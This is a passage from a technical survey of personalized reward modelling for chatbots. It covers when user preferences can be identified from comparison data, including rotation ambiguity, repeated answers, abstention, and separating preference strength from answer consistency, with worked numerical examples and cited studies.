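Very different values of w_u can produce the same predictions. If R is any invertible K × K matrix, replacing V by VR and every w_u by R⁻¹w_u gives the reward e·V·R·R⁻¹·w_u, which equals the original e·V·w_u because R and R⁻¹ cancel. Fitting the predictions therefore doesn't establish that w_u is a profile of the user, with one weight for length, another for warmth and so on.

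In the example above, the user had weights of 0.5 and 1, and response a was ahead by 2 and 1. If we keep the first shared score and replace the second with the sum of the two, response a is ahead by 2 and 3. The user's weights become −0.5 and 1, and the difference in reward is still −0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 2. If the first score measures length, the user appeared to like length before and now appears to dislike it, even though the length score and every prediction are unchanged.

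The product V·w_u, the user's whole reward direction, does stay the same. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* therefore reports only whole directions, for individual users and for the population. Shenfeld and colleagues also point out the ambiguity, which they noticed because the weights or the scores tended to grow very large in training. To control this, they added a penalty on large weights. The penalty restricts the scale of the weights but leaves their rotation undetermined, because rotating a vector does not change its length.

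Fixing the coordinates by convention would remove this ambiguity and make the weights comparable across fits, but Vera and Hugo would still be merged into the same reward direction.

### Signed and non-negative weights

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, while PReF and Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) also allow negative weights. With only one shared score, LoRe must give everyone the same reward, but signed weights can represent people with opposite preferences. The RBD paper tested this on 60 simulated users whose preferences were set in advance. Using one shared score, LoRe predicted 51 per cent of choices and RBD predicted 89 per cent. LoRe caught up once it had two scores, because the second could be the reverse of the first.

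The two rules also represent consistency differently. With signed weights, a user who is twice as consistent has weights twice as large. LoRe's weights always add up to 1, so it represents a less consistent user by mixing scores that cancel. If its two scores are "more detail" and "less detail", a user who very consistently prefers detail has weights of 1 and 0. A user who wants detail just as much but is only a fifth as consistent gets 0.6 and 0.4, because 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Someone reading those weights as a profile could mistakenly conclude that the second user is torn between detail and brevity.

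Requiring non-negative weights reduces the ambiguity from R, since most choices of R would make some user's weights negative, but it doesn't always remove it. If every user's weight on the first of two scores lies between 0.25 and 0.75, we can replace the scores with a 75/25 blend and a 25/75 blend of the originals. All the weights remain valid and no prediction changes, but a user whose weights were 0.75 and 0.25 now has weights of 1 and 0, and so appears to have a pure taste.

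### Mixtures that follow the prompt

Some mixtures don't place users at all. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train K reward functions, or heads, on comparisons with no record of who made them. A small network called a router reads the prompt and decides how much weight each head gets:

P(a over b) = Σ_k π_k(prompt) × σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b))

In a second stage, the router also takes as input a statement of what the user wants, such as humour or scientific rigour, and is trained on about 50 examples of each criterion. Each update multiplies a head's weight by a factor based on how well the head predicted the user's choice. At one setting of the method's temperature, this factor equals the probability the head assigned to that choice, so the update is the E-step applied to a single comparison. On RPR, a dataset of comparisons with stated criteria, MiCRo predicted 82 per cent of choices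 correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a single reward.

Two users who write the same prompt and state the same criterion get the same scores, whatever they clicked on before. Shen and colleagues suggest that a user's interaction history could serve as context, but their experiments used explicit and partly synthetic criteria. The heads learn habits that many annotators share, so those habits affect every user's scores.

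### What supports a component's label?

Researchers often name the parts of these models, and the names can sound like values. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses on each of PReF's axes. It produced names such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to the attributes they had used to build the simulated users. The axes were principal components, ordered by how much variation each explains, which is a reasonable way to choose among the many equivalent sets of axes. But the names describe responses, so Omar and a person who truly wants brevity would both sit at the concise end of the conciseness axis.

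The names can also depend on which language model writes the examples. The RBD paper defines a concept by having a language model write pairs of responses that differ only in that concept, then averaging the differences between their embeddings. When two language models wrote pairs from the same prompts, the cosine between the resulting directions was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite).

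Shen and colleagues tested how well each head in MiCRo predicted 14 qualities, such as clarity and verbosity, and found that different heads did best on different ones. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* examined the same architecture more closely and reached a less favourable conclusion. It used a dataset with four broad categories of prompt, such as cooking and fiction, which the models didn't see in training. In MiCRo, only 50 per cent of the prompts that gave a head its highest weights came from that head's main category. MiCRo's training rewards even use of the heads, which might explain this, but an ordinary mixture without that reward also spread its weight almost evenly and reached just 61 per cent.

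The researchers then kept the architecture but changed the training objective, with penalties that encourage the model to use few heads per prompt, use all the heads overall and make the heads disagree. The share rose to 85 per cent, but accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the ordinary mixture. To test the heads' causal effect, the researchers labelled a head on RPR by the prompts that activated it and then gave it all the weight. This corrected more than 60 per cent of the predictions about the labelled attribute that had been wrong without the head. Heads chosen at random also changed many predictions, so only the labelled heads' margin over them supports the labels.

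On a large collection of real comparisons, the labels describe tasks, such as solving a competitive mathematics problem or summarizing a text, because the router receives only the prompt. The labels show when a head is used but not what it rewards. If the people who judged mathematics answers tended to click on the longer one, the mathematics head would have learned to favor longer answers, and its label would still be accurate.

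### Where a habit goes when the model has no place for it

The table compares the three families by which terms of the composite formula they can represent for each user. It assumes ordinary comparisons in which the responses appear in random order.

| Term | Variational (VPL) | Mixture (EM-DPO) | Low-rank (LoRe, PReF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and content habits (w, h) | Combined in z | Combined in the type | Combined in w_u |
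| Consistency (β) | Scale of the reward for that z | Only as a difference between types | Size of the weights if signed; cancelling scores if not |
| Position (c) and random answers (λ) | No term; look like low consistency | No term; shift the type probabilities | No term; shrink the weights or make them cancel |

None of the three models has separate parameters for w and h, so they differ mainly in how they handle the last row. Suppose a user clicks at random and picks the concise answer in ten of twenty comparisons. A low-rank model with signed weights gives this user a weight near zero on conciseness, which is a fair summary of clicks that contain no information. The mixture from the earlier example has only two types, one that picks concise answers 80 per cent of the time and one that picks them 30 per cent of the time. Since 50 is closer to 30, it assigns a probability of 0.94 to the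 user wanting detail.

A strong enough position habit can have the same effect. A user may like concise answers as much as type 1 does but almost always click on the first option. When the pull toward that option is c = 4, the user picks the concise answer only 53 per cent of the time. With enough comparisons, the mixture moves this user to type 2 and predicts the opposite length preference, even though the habit has nothing to do with length.

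Each type in a mixture model also combines several preferences. If most people who like concise answers also like a blunt tone, the model for type 1 will score blunt answers higher, and Omar will get blunt answers because he clicked on short ones. A low-rank model with separate scores for length and tone could get his taste in length wrong and still learn his taste in tone. With too few shared scores, its estimates of the two would change together, and it would make the same mistake as the mixture model.

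## What do repeated answers from one person identify?

The variational, mixture and low-rank models that represent individual users all rely on a record of which comparisons came from the same person. This record limits what any model fitted to it can reveal, and the limits depend on what the person answered. A *repeat* is a person's second answer to the same question, while *multiple answers* are one person's answers to different questions.

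### One label per person

Suppose 1,000 people each choose once between responses A and B, nobody records who chose what, and each response gets 500 votes. Everyone may have chosen at random, or half the people might always choose A and the other half always B. A developer can safely ignore the disagreement in the first case, but in the second, a chatbot that always gives response A fails half its users.

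Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that any test based on single anonymous labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two populations, however many people answer. An uneven split leaves the same problem. If 70 per cent of labels favour A, everyone might choose A 70 per cent of the time, 70 per cent of people might always choose A, or the truth might be anything in between.

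### Asking the same person twice

Repeated answers distinguish the two populations. Coin-flippers give the same answer twice only half the time, while people in the divided population always do.

Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a formula for any population. A choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and m is the average answer a person would give over endless repeats. Someone who chooses A 70 per cent of the time has m = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Across people, m has mean μ and variance τ, which the paper calls persistent disagreement. Coin-flippers all have m = 0, so τ = 0. In the divided population, m is +1 for half the people and −1 for the other half, so τ = 1, the highest possible value.

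If Y₁ and Y₂ are one person's two answers, then:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = τ

For any one person, the two answers are independent and each averages m, so their product averages m². Across people, the product averages E[m²] and each answer averages μ. The covariance between the two answers is the average product minus the product of the averages, or E[m²] − μ², which is the variance of m.

The result can also be written in terms of how often answers disagree. Two answers disagree when their product is −1, so the probability of disagreement is (1 − average product) / 2. The average product is μ² for two different people and μ² + τ for one person answering twice. Subtracting gives:

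disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

In the earlier 70/30 split, two people picked at random disagree 42 per cent of the time. If people contradict their own earlier answer 25 per cent of the time, the gap is 17 points and τ = 0.34. If each person chose A 70 per cent of the time, people would contradict themselves as often as they disagree with each other, and τ would be 0. If 70 per cent of people always chose A and the rest always chose B, nobody would contradict themselves and τ would be 0.84, the maximum for a 70/30 split.

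τ is a single number about a population's answers to one question, and very different populations can share it. In one population, half the people choose A 75 per cent of the time and half choose it 25 per cent of the time. In another, an eighth always choose A, an eighth always choose B and the rest flip a coin. Both have μ = 0 and τ = 0.25, and every pattern of two or even three answers is equally common in both. They differ only from the fourth answer on: 16.0 per cent of people choose A all four times in the first population, compared with 17.2 per cent in the second.

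Estimating even this one number takes a lot of data. By the paper's bounds, 1,000 pairs of repeats and 10,000 single labels on the same question give a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.15. The bounds are cautious, but few developers would put one question to so many people. The disagreement formula can estimate an average τ over many questions from only three answers to each. One randomly chosen person answers the question twice and another answers it once. The gap between how often different people disagree and how often one person's two answers disagree, averaged over questions, estimates half the average τ.

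### Memory and changes of mind

The derivation assumes that m stays the same between a person's two answers and that nothing else connects them. Memory can connect them. If half the coin-flippers remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, 75 per cent of pairs match, and the formula gives τ = 0.5 for a population with no persistent disagreement. Changes of mind lower the covariance. If 10 per cent of each side in the divided population switch between the two occasions, it falls from 1 to 0.8.

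A longer wait between repeated questions weakens memory but gives people more time to change their minds. It also affects what counts as persistent. Someone in a hurry all afternoon will still be impatient ten minutes later, but perhaps not a month later. This impatience therefore adds to τ over the short interval but looks like noise over the long one.

### Letting people abstain

A forced choice also hides people who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues model a person's underlying answer as A, B or neither, where "neither" covers ties, refusals and responses the person can't compare. They assume that when only A and B are offered, a person whose underlying answer is "neither" picks each with equal probability. The share of underlying answers that are "neither" is α.

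Repeated answers can't reveal when people with no preference are guessing. When nobody prefers either response, two forced answers from the same person match half the time. The same is true of coin-flippers, who lean one way each time they answer, but not consistently the same way. An abstain button separates these two populations because only the indifferent people press it. The proportion of answers that use the button is α. The button can't separate coin-flippers from the divided population, since neither group presses it. Identifying both α and τ requires both repeated answers and an abstain button.

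The value of τ does limit how many underlying answers can be "neither", because people who have no preference can't also disagree persistently. In the model, τ can be at most 1 − α − μ², so in the 70/30 example with τ = 0.34, at most half the underlying answers can be "neither".

It is optimistic to assume that undecided people pick either answer with equal probability. If they tend to click on the left, single labels no longer identify even μ, because a majority for A could come from people who have no preference and saw A on the left.

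### Habits persist too

In a left–right population, half the people always choose the left response and half always choose the right, without reading either. If A is always on the left, half the labels favour A, everyone gives the same answer twice, and τ = 1. These data are identical to those from the divided population, although nobody here has an opinion about A or B.

| Population | Labels for A | Same answer twice | Use of an abstain button |
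|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Divided | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Left–right, A always on the left | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking someone the same question repeatedly shows what is consistent in their answers, but that consistency can come from a habit as well as a value. For example, a person might tend to choose whichever response appears first. Exact repeats can't distinguish this habit from a real preference because the order stays the same, but reversing the order would expose it.

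Saravanan and colleagues let a person's type include any stable source of variation, and they warn that τ may reflect nuisance factors, such as different rubrics or readings of the task, as well as lasting differences in values. The two annotators who read "helpful" differently would add to τ even if they wanted the same thing from a chatbot.

The paper's decision rule does not allow for this. A developer following it would ask for more information when α is high, personalize when only τ is high, and otherwise treat disagreement as noise. In the left–right population, the developer would personalize for two sets of preferences that nobody holds.

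The rule has been validated only on synthetic data, which the researchers generated from the constructions in their own proofs. They gave it 512 single labels per question, plus between 2 and 64 pairs of repeats and equally many answers from a form with an abstain option. With single labels alone, the rule chose the right action about as often as chance. It reliably recognized all three situations only when it had both the repeats and the answers from the abstain form. This is a useful check on the mathematics, but the simulation defined the right action by τ and α, so personalizing for left-clickers could not count as a mistake.

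An abstain button would help the developer detect some of them. Suppose people click on their usual side only when they have no preference, and would abstain if they could. Repeats would then give τ = 1 and the button would give α = 1. The model rules out that combination, so the developer would learn that forced guesses aren't random. But people who click without reading would probably ignore the button too.

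Habits that concern content can hide differences in what people want or make people who want the same thing look different. Vera and Hugo want opposite things but choose alike, so a population of Veras and Hugos has τ = 0. Hugo and Nora both want short answers, but when one answer is a unit longer than the other, Hugo picks the longer one 73 per cent of the time and Nora picks it 38 per cent of the time. A population split evenly between Hugos and Noras therefore has τ = 0.125, although they all want the same thing.

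### Why three options can reveal more than two

A personalized reward model has to predict a person's answers to new questions, so learning how they answer a single question is not enough. Suppose each person has a list of weights v on the features of a response. These weights mix values, habits and consistency, as the weights in a low-rank model do. The aim is to learn how v is distributed across the population.

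Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one binary comparison per person does not identify this distribution, even with infinitely many people. In their counterexample, half the population has weights v and the other half has −v. Each response in any pair then gets half the votes, whether v is large, small or zero, because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. So here, no choice of question can distinguish the coin-flip population from the divided one.

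One choice per person among three responses can be enough to distinguish opposite tastes from indifference. Suppose length is the only feature, and people see a short, a medium and a long response, each one unit longer than the last. If nobody cares about length, a third of people choose the medium response. If half have a weight of +2 on length and half have −2, only 12 per cent do, because both groups avoid the middle. With only two responses, people would split evenly between them in either case.

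The general theorem comes from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. People need only name their favourite, not rank all the options. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that choices follow the multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry formula. It also requires that:

- each choice offers at least three responses;
- the features of every response vary freely over a range around zero;
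- people's weights are independent of the responses they see;
- extreme weights are rare enough that the averages of v, v², v³ and so on determine the whole distribution, as they do for normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

The independence condition would fail for a chatbot that had already adapted to its users, since people with different weights would then see different responses.

The choice formula is just as important. If 12 per cent of people choose the medium response, one answer per person can't by itself rule out that everyone chooses it 12 per cent of the time and each extreme 44 per cent of the time. The formula rules this out because, under it, no single weight on length can make a person choose both extremes more often than the medium response.

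Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites that each made up 30 per cent of the population. Each user chose once between phrases describing behaviour. With three options instead of two, EM-DPO's accuracy rose from 51.5 to 58.4 per cent for one of the opposites and from 55.0 to 58.4 for the other, but fell from 65.1 to 63.4 for the third personality. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 71 to 77 per cent. The gains appeared where the theorem predicts them, but they were small. A choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of identification.

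### Why this is compatible with the covariance formula

The covariance formula uses only binary choices, yet it detects the kind of disagreement that can't be seen in the counterexample, because it uses two answers per person instead of one. If people with weights v and −v answer the same question twice, each person's two answers match more than half the time, and more often the larger v is. Chidambaram and colleagues sometimes state their claim more broadly, for any finite number of binary answers per person, but their proof doesn't support that version.

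A series expansion shows what single answers leave out. If x is the difference in length between two responses and v is a person's weight on length, then:

σ(vx) = 1/2 + vx/4 − (vx)³/48 + …

The average across people depends on the averages of v, v³ and higher odd powers, but not on the average of v², which is needed to measure the spread of the weights. A second answer from the same person provides information about v², because for small x the covariance of the two answers is about x²/4 times the variance of v. Repeating questions with many different values of x provides information about the higher even powers as well. Under the theorem's other conditions, two independent binary answers per person would therefore also identify the distribution.

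Saravanan and colleagues recover one number for each question without assuming a formula for how people choose. Chidambaram and colleagues recover a whole distribution, but they do assume such a formula. Saravanan and colleagues describe the two results as complementary, since repeated answers can show that disagreement persists and richer choices can then reveal its structure.

However, the system can't work out each user's preferences from a distribution alone. The distribution may show that a tenth of users strongly dislike long answers, but one three-way choice from each user is weak evidence of which users those are. Chidambaram and colleagues also show how to recover one person's weights from binary comparisons. If the system knows how likely the person is to choose each response in enough different pairs, the log-odds of those probabilities give a set of linear equations for the weights.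 The pairs must differ in at least as many independent ways as there are features. A single answer reveals a choice rather than a probability, so in practice the person must answer many more questions than there are features. The number needed grows as reward models use more features.

### When there are only two types

If the population contains only two types of people, one binary answer per person can be enough to identify each type's preferences. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies a fixed list of items for which each type has its own Bradley–Terry scores. The data are the overall percentages of people who prefer each item to each other item. With at least five items, these percentages generically identify both sets of scores and the share of each type, up to the labels of the types. This means that the result holds for all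 possible scores and shares except a set of measure zero, which values drawn at random would almost never fall into.

Counting the unknowns suggests why four items are too few. With two types and n items, there are 2(n − 1) free scores, since only differences matter within each type, plus one unknown for the first type's share. Each pair of items gives one equation, so four items give six equations for seven unknowns, while five give ten equations for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution when the equations are nonlinear, and Fang and colleagues call mixtures of this kind "notoriously difficult to analyze". Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to prove uniqueness. They also show that four items are enough if people choose their favourite out of three or rank the full list.

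The counterexample with weights v and −v doesn't contradict this, because two equally common types with exactly opposite scores belong to the exceptional set. But populations near that set are almost as difficult to identify. If the opposite types make up 51 and 49 per cent of the population, and each has a reward difference of 1 between two items, then 50.5 per cent of answers favour one item. It would take about 47,000 answers for this to differ from an even split by two standard errors, and more to reveal two types. Zhang and colleagues avoid such difficulties by assuming that the exact percentages of answers are available.

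The problem is easier when we know which answers came from the same person. Most of the earlier methods that Zhang and colleagues review need groups of comparisons from the same type of user, and one needs at least three comparisons per group. Chatbots rarely show the same five responses to a whole population, so for personalized reward models, linking each user's answers is more practical than using a fixed list of responses.

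### How many comparisons does each user need?

If users have something in common, a system can learn the shared part from everyone and ask each user only about the rest. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, count the comparisons this takes when each user has an ideal point and prefers items closer to it, as in PAL. All users share the same distance measure, which the system doesn't know in advance.

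With d features, an ideal point consists of d numbers. The shared measure of distance consists of D = d(d + 1)/2 numbers, one for each feature and one for each pair of features. With K users, there are therefore D + dK unknowns. Every user must answer at least d comparisons, and the average per user must be at least d + D/K.

With ten features (d = 10), D is 55, so a system that learns from one user alone needs at least 65 comparisons. With 100 users, the minimum falls to an average of 10.55 comparisons per user. Canal and colleagues show that this minimum can be enough if the pairs are well chosen and there are at least D + d + 1 items to choose from, or 66 here.

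These counts assume that each comparison reveals exactly how much closer one item is than the other (in squared distance). A click reveals only which item is closer, and that answer is sometimes wrong, so 10.55 is not a realistic estimate of the clicks needed. Canal and colleagues analyse noisy binary answers separately. They bound the prediction error and, under assumptions about the noise, the error in recovering the ideal points and the distance measure. Sharing still reduces the number of comparisons needed per user.

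Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, obtain a similar reduction in comparisons without assuming ideal points. Their model gives each user a separate smooth preference function over a few hidden features of the items. Learning all the functions together takes substantially fewer comparisons per user than learning each one alone. The method also gives confidence intervals for an individual's scores. Because comparisons don't determine a user's average score, the method sets it to zero.

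Sharing helps a system locate an ideal point precisely, but a content habit can still shift the point it finds. Suppose a user's ideal answer is 200 words long. Let x be an answer's length in units of 200 words, and suppose its score falls by the square of its distance from the ideal, (x − 1)². The user also skims, which adds 2 to the score for every 200 words. The total score is −(x − 1)² + 2x, which equals −(x − 2)² + 3. This user therefore makes the same choices as someone without the habit whose ideal answer is 400 words long.

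## Can a strong preference be told from a consistent way of answering?

Even when a user has no content habits, we can't fully separate the strength of their preferences from the consistency of their answers. In the composite formula, the consistency parameter β multiplies the difference in reward between two responses, so the user's choices depend on the product of β and that difference.

Ida strongly prefers thorough answers but clicks in a hurry. Her reward for the thorough answer is 2 higher than for the brief one, and her β is 0.5. Tomas only mildly prefers the thorough answer, with a reward gap of 0.5, but he compares carefully and has a β of 2. Multiplying the reward gap by β gives 1 in both cases, so each picks the thorough answer 73 per cent of the time.

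### What more answers from the same person add

The log-odds of a choice, ln(p / (1 − p)), give the product directly. If Ida picks one response 88 per cent of the time in one pair and 73 per cent of the time in another, the log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the first gap in reward is about twice as large as the second. With enough varied pairs, a model can work out the direction of her preferences, meaning how much each feature matters relative to the others.

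We can't determine the overall size of Ida's rewards from her choices, because dividing all the rewards by 4 and multiplying her β by 4 leaves every choice probability the same, including for pairs she hasn't seen.

Asking the same question twice doesn't measure consistency directly, because the rate of matching answers also depends on the product of preference strength and consistency. On the pair above, Ida and Tomas each give the same answer twice about 61 per cent of the time.

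Economists call several choices by the same person *panel data*. Panel data can reveal changes within a person as well as differences between people. If Ida's log-odds are half as large on every pair late at night, and we assume her values don't depend on the hour, then her β has halved. We then know the ratio of her two βs but not the value of either.

### A long dispute in econometrics

Econometricians call β the *scale*, and they have argued for decades about whether choice data can reveal how it differs between people. Swait and Louviere pointed out in 1993 that two sets of choices can produce different estimated weights just because one set is noisier. They proposed letting the scale differ between the data sets and then testing whether the weights otherwise agree. The test can recover the ratio of the scales if both groups have the same tastes.

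A popular later model, the mixed logit, gives each consumer a separate list of weights drawn from a distribution, usually a normal one. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an objection from some researchers, who argued that much of the apparent variety in taste is really variety in scale. In their view, some people choose more randomly than others, which makes all of a person's weights larger or smaller together. The paper combined both kinds of variation in one model and compared it with the alternatives on ten data sets. Models that allowed for differences in scale tended to fit better.

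In a 2012 reply, Hess and Rose accepted that people differ in consistency, but argued that these models could not separate these differences from differences in taste. They saw the competing models as different ways of specifying a distribution of weights, and attributed the better fit to a more flexible distribution.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, traced the problem to correlations between weights. Suppose half of users have fitted weights of 1 on accuracy and 1 on clarity, and the other half have 2 and 2. The second half may be twice as consistent, or people who care more about accuracy may also tend to care more about clarity. A mixed logit that lets the weights correlate can represent both situations, but none of the models Hess and Train examined can distinguish them. A model that assumes scale is the only source of correlation will attribute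 the whole pattern to scale, even if correlated preferences caused it.

Specialists now seem to treat the point as routine. A slide in the Choice Modelling Academy's *Day 2 Session 2 B Mixed Logit* (2025) recommends correlated weights because they allow for differences in scale, and adds in brackets "but of course cannot disentangle it!"

The same caution applies to a personalized reward model whose latent gives one user's rewards a larger scale than another's.

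### Fixing the size of everyone's rewards

To separate the strength of a preference from the consistency of the answers, a developer has to add something that the comparisons don't contain. The simplest option is to assume a fixed scale for the rewards.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) studied this problem in competitive games, where a careful player in a low-stakes game can behave just like an erratic player in a high-stakes one. They required the squares of the reward weights to add up to 1, and proved that the players' behaviour then identifies both the weights and the temperature (1/β). The proof also requires enough variation in play to separate the features, and players who don't choose uniformly at random.

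If the assumed length is wrong, the estimated direction is still correct, but the temperature is off by the same factor as the length. In a simulation, Virk and colleagues assumed lengths from one-tenth to ten times the true value, and the error in direction stayed small.

For personalized reward models, the rule means assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. If thoroughness is the only feature, Ida and Tomas would both get a weight of 1 and a β of 1. This halves Ida's preference and doubles Tomas's, but both would still receive thorough answers.

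A model can also learn how consistently each group answers. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, divide the difference in reward by a temperature that the model learns for each "value group". They form the groups from individual annotations, using the annotators' stated reasons, an existing taxonomy of values or the annotators' backgrounds. If all groups had the same reward function, comparisons would identify the ratios between their temperatures. But here the reward also depends on the group, so a flexible enough network could double a group's rewards and its temperature without changing any prediction. A penalty on the size of the group embeddings may lead training to favour one of these solutions, but the annotators' choices contain no evidence about which is right.

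### Calibrating on a known reward

Another approach is to ask people to give feedback according to a reward function that the developer already knows. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using simulated users who gave feedback on routes through a grid of coloured cells. In a calibration phase, each user received four known reward functions and gave five pieces of feedback on each. The researchers chose the β that made this feedback most probable, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

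When feedback was very unreliable, inferences using the fitted β were much better than those using the common default of 1, and nearly as good as those using the true β. Fitting β also helped with feedback from real people, whose errors needn't follow the formula.

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true reward favours response a by 1, but the user picks b by mistake. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 38 per cent if we assume β = 0.5, 12 per cent if β = 2 and 0.7 per cent if β = 5. Assuming a high β therefore makes a single mistake strong evidence against the true reward. If the user never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever β we assume.

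They advise erring on the low side when β is uncertain. This is sensible for inferring one user's reward from a limited set of candidates, as in their experiments, but less so for comparing users. If we assume Tomas has a β of 0.5, we conclude that his gap is 2 when it is really 0.5.

A chatbot developer might ask users to judge some pairs of answers by a stated rule, such as preferring whichever answer cites more sources. This works only if users apply the rule as consistently as they follow their own taste. The rule's reward must also be in the same units as the user's own, which was easy to arrange in the grid because both rewards came from the same family. Ghosal and colleagues recommend fitting β separately for comparisons and demonstrations, since one may be much harder to give than the other.

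The paper describes its calibration phase as favouring simplicity over practicality, and suggests that one could instead fit β to feedback on an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards. But this average requires a prior distribution over rewards, and the size of the rewards in that prior then determines how the product of β and the reward is split between the two.

### Anchors

An anchor is a question or response whose value the developer knows or assumes to be equal for all users. Suppose everyone has a reward gap of 1 on a certain pair of responses. Tomas picks the better response 88 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 2, and Ida picks it 62 per cent of the time, which gives 0.5. Since the gap is 1, these log-odds are their βs. For the thorough and brief answers, the product of β and the gap was 1 for both users, so dividing by β recovers a gap of 0.5 for Tomas and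 2 for Ida.

The result is reliable only if the gap is the same for everyone. Someone with a β of 2 who cares only a quarter as much about the anchor as everyone else would also pick the better response 62 per cent of the time, and we would wrongly conclude that this person is inconsistent.

It's also hard to find suitable anchors. People are most likely to agree about obvious cases, such as a correct sum versus a wrong one. But if the gap is 10, Ida picks the better response 99.3 per cent of the time and Tomas almost always does, so it would take hundreds of answers to tell them apart. A useful anchor needs a modest gap that is the same for everyone, but tastes are most likely to differ when the gap is modest.

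Even with a perfect anchor, estimating Ida's β takes many answers. After 100 answers, her observed rate of 62 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so her β could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Her gap on the thorough answer could then be anywhere from about 1 to 10.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves a related result for a model that gives each response a mean reward r and a spread s. Comparisons alone can't determine either one, because multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. The paper solves this by adding two labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold and one for whether it exceeds an upper threshold. The probabilities of exceeding these thresholds give two equations for each response's r and s.

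For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the lower one 84 per cent of the time and the upper one 50 per cent of the time. On the Gaussian curve, the mean r is then one standard deviation s above the lower threshold and equal to the upper one, so r = 1 and s = 1. If the response exceeded the lower threshold only 69 per cent of the time, r would still be 1 but s would be 2.

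This convincingly solves the paper's own problem, but s describes how much opinions of a response vary, whereas β describes a user. The anchor labels in the experiments came from external reward models or AI judges, which set the same units for everyone. Asking each user for these labels would create another problem, because users may place the thresholds differently.

### Random answers and low consistency

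Random answers are easier to tell from low consistency, because a user who answers at random 10 per cent of the time (λ = 0.1) will pick the option with the larger reward at most 95 per cent of the time, however easy the question. The table compares this user with one who never answers at random, on increasingly easy questions.

| Difference in reward | β = 1, λ = 0.1 | β = 0.89, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
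| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 91% | 94% |
| 6 | 95% | 99.5% |

On hard questions, the two users' choices are indistinguishable. In 100 very easy ones, the first user makes about five mistakes and the second usually makes one or none. The developer doesn't need to know the exact gap between the options, only that it is very large for this user. One way to check is to make the questions even easier. Mistakes caused by a low β keep getting rarer, but random ones don't.

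This method assumes that users lapse as often on easy questions as on hard ones. They may lapse more often on easy questions if obvious choices bore them and they stop reading, or less often if they answer too quickly to lose concentration.

Almost any positive β predicts the same answer to a very easy question, so these questions identify λ but make poor anchors for β. A developer who wants to estimate both parameters therefore needs harder questions as well. If Tomas had a λ of 0.1, he would pick the better response on the anchor 84 per cent of the time instead of 88, and a calculation that ignored lapses would put his β at 1.7.

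### Adding up the rewards of different users

RLHF usually penalizes a chatbot for moving too far from the original model, so larger differences in reward move it further. Without that penalty, the chatbot would only have to find the highest-scoring response for one user, and the scale of the rewards wouldn't matter. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of two responses and the penalty has a weight of 1. Training raises the probability of the better response to 73 per cent if the fitted rewards differ by 1, and to 88 per cent if they differ by 2. If two users care equally but one answers more consistently, that user's fitted rewards will differ more, and they will get a more strongly personalized chatbot.

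The scale matters even more when one response has to suit several people. Suppose Ida and Tomas share a work assistant that must choose between tables and prose. Ida prefers tables by 2 and Tomas prefers prose by 1. If we can compare the strength of two people's preferences at all, the average favours tables. But each fitted reward is the strength of the preference multiplied by that person's β, which gives 1 for Ida and 2 for Tomas. Tomas's is larger because he clicks more reliably, so the average of the fitted rewards favours prose.

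When Poddar and colleagues trained a single policy to serve many latents, the rewards differed in scale between latents. Latents with larger rewards can dominate the training, and disagreements between users are hard to see if their rewards aren't comparable. Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to the other responses in the data. This score lies between 0 and 1, and it improved the policies in some of their simulated control tasks.

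They justify the change by observing that choice probabilities, unlike raw rewards, are on the same scale for every latent. They give the example that rewards of 100 and 50 predict the same choice as rewards of 50 and 0. But these pairs differ only by an added constant, which leaves the gap at 50, whereas a change in scale would alter the gap.

Probabilities also depend on β. Suppose two users give three responses rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but one has a β of 2 and the other 0.5. The new score puts the best response 0.86 above the worst for the first user and 0.35 above it for the second. The fitted rewards differ by a factor of 4 and the new scores by a factor of about 2.4, so the method reduces the advantage of consistent users without removing it. It treats equal probabilities as equally strong preferences, which is only correct if everyone has the same β.

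Averaging these scores over users gives the Borda count, the probability that a random user prefers a response to a random alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that with unlimited data, direct preference optimization already ranks responses by Borda count when it fits one model to all users. So if the alternatives come from the same distribution, a developer who fits a latent for each user and then averages these scores gets the same ranking as one who uses no latents.

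In one example, one type of user gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, at 5. The Borda count ranks the first response above the second, but if everyone becomes half as consistent while their values stay the same, the order reverses.

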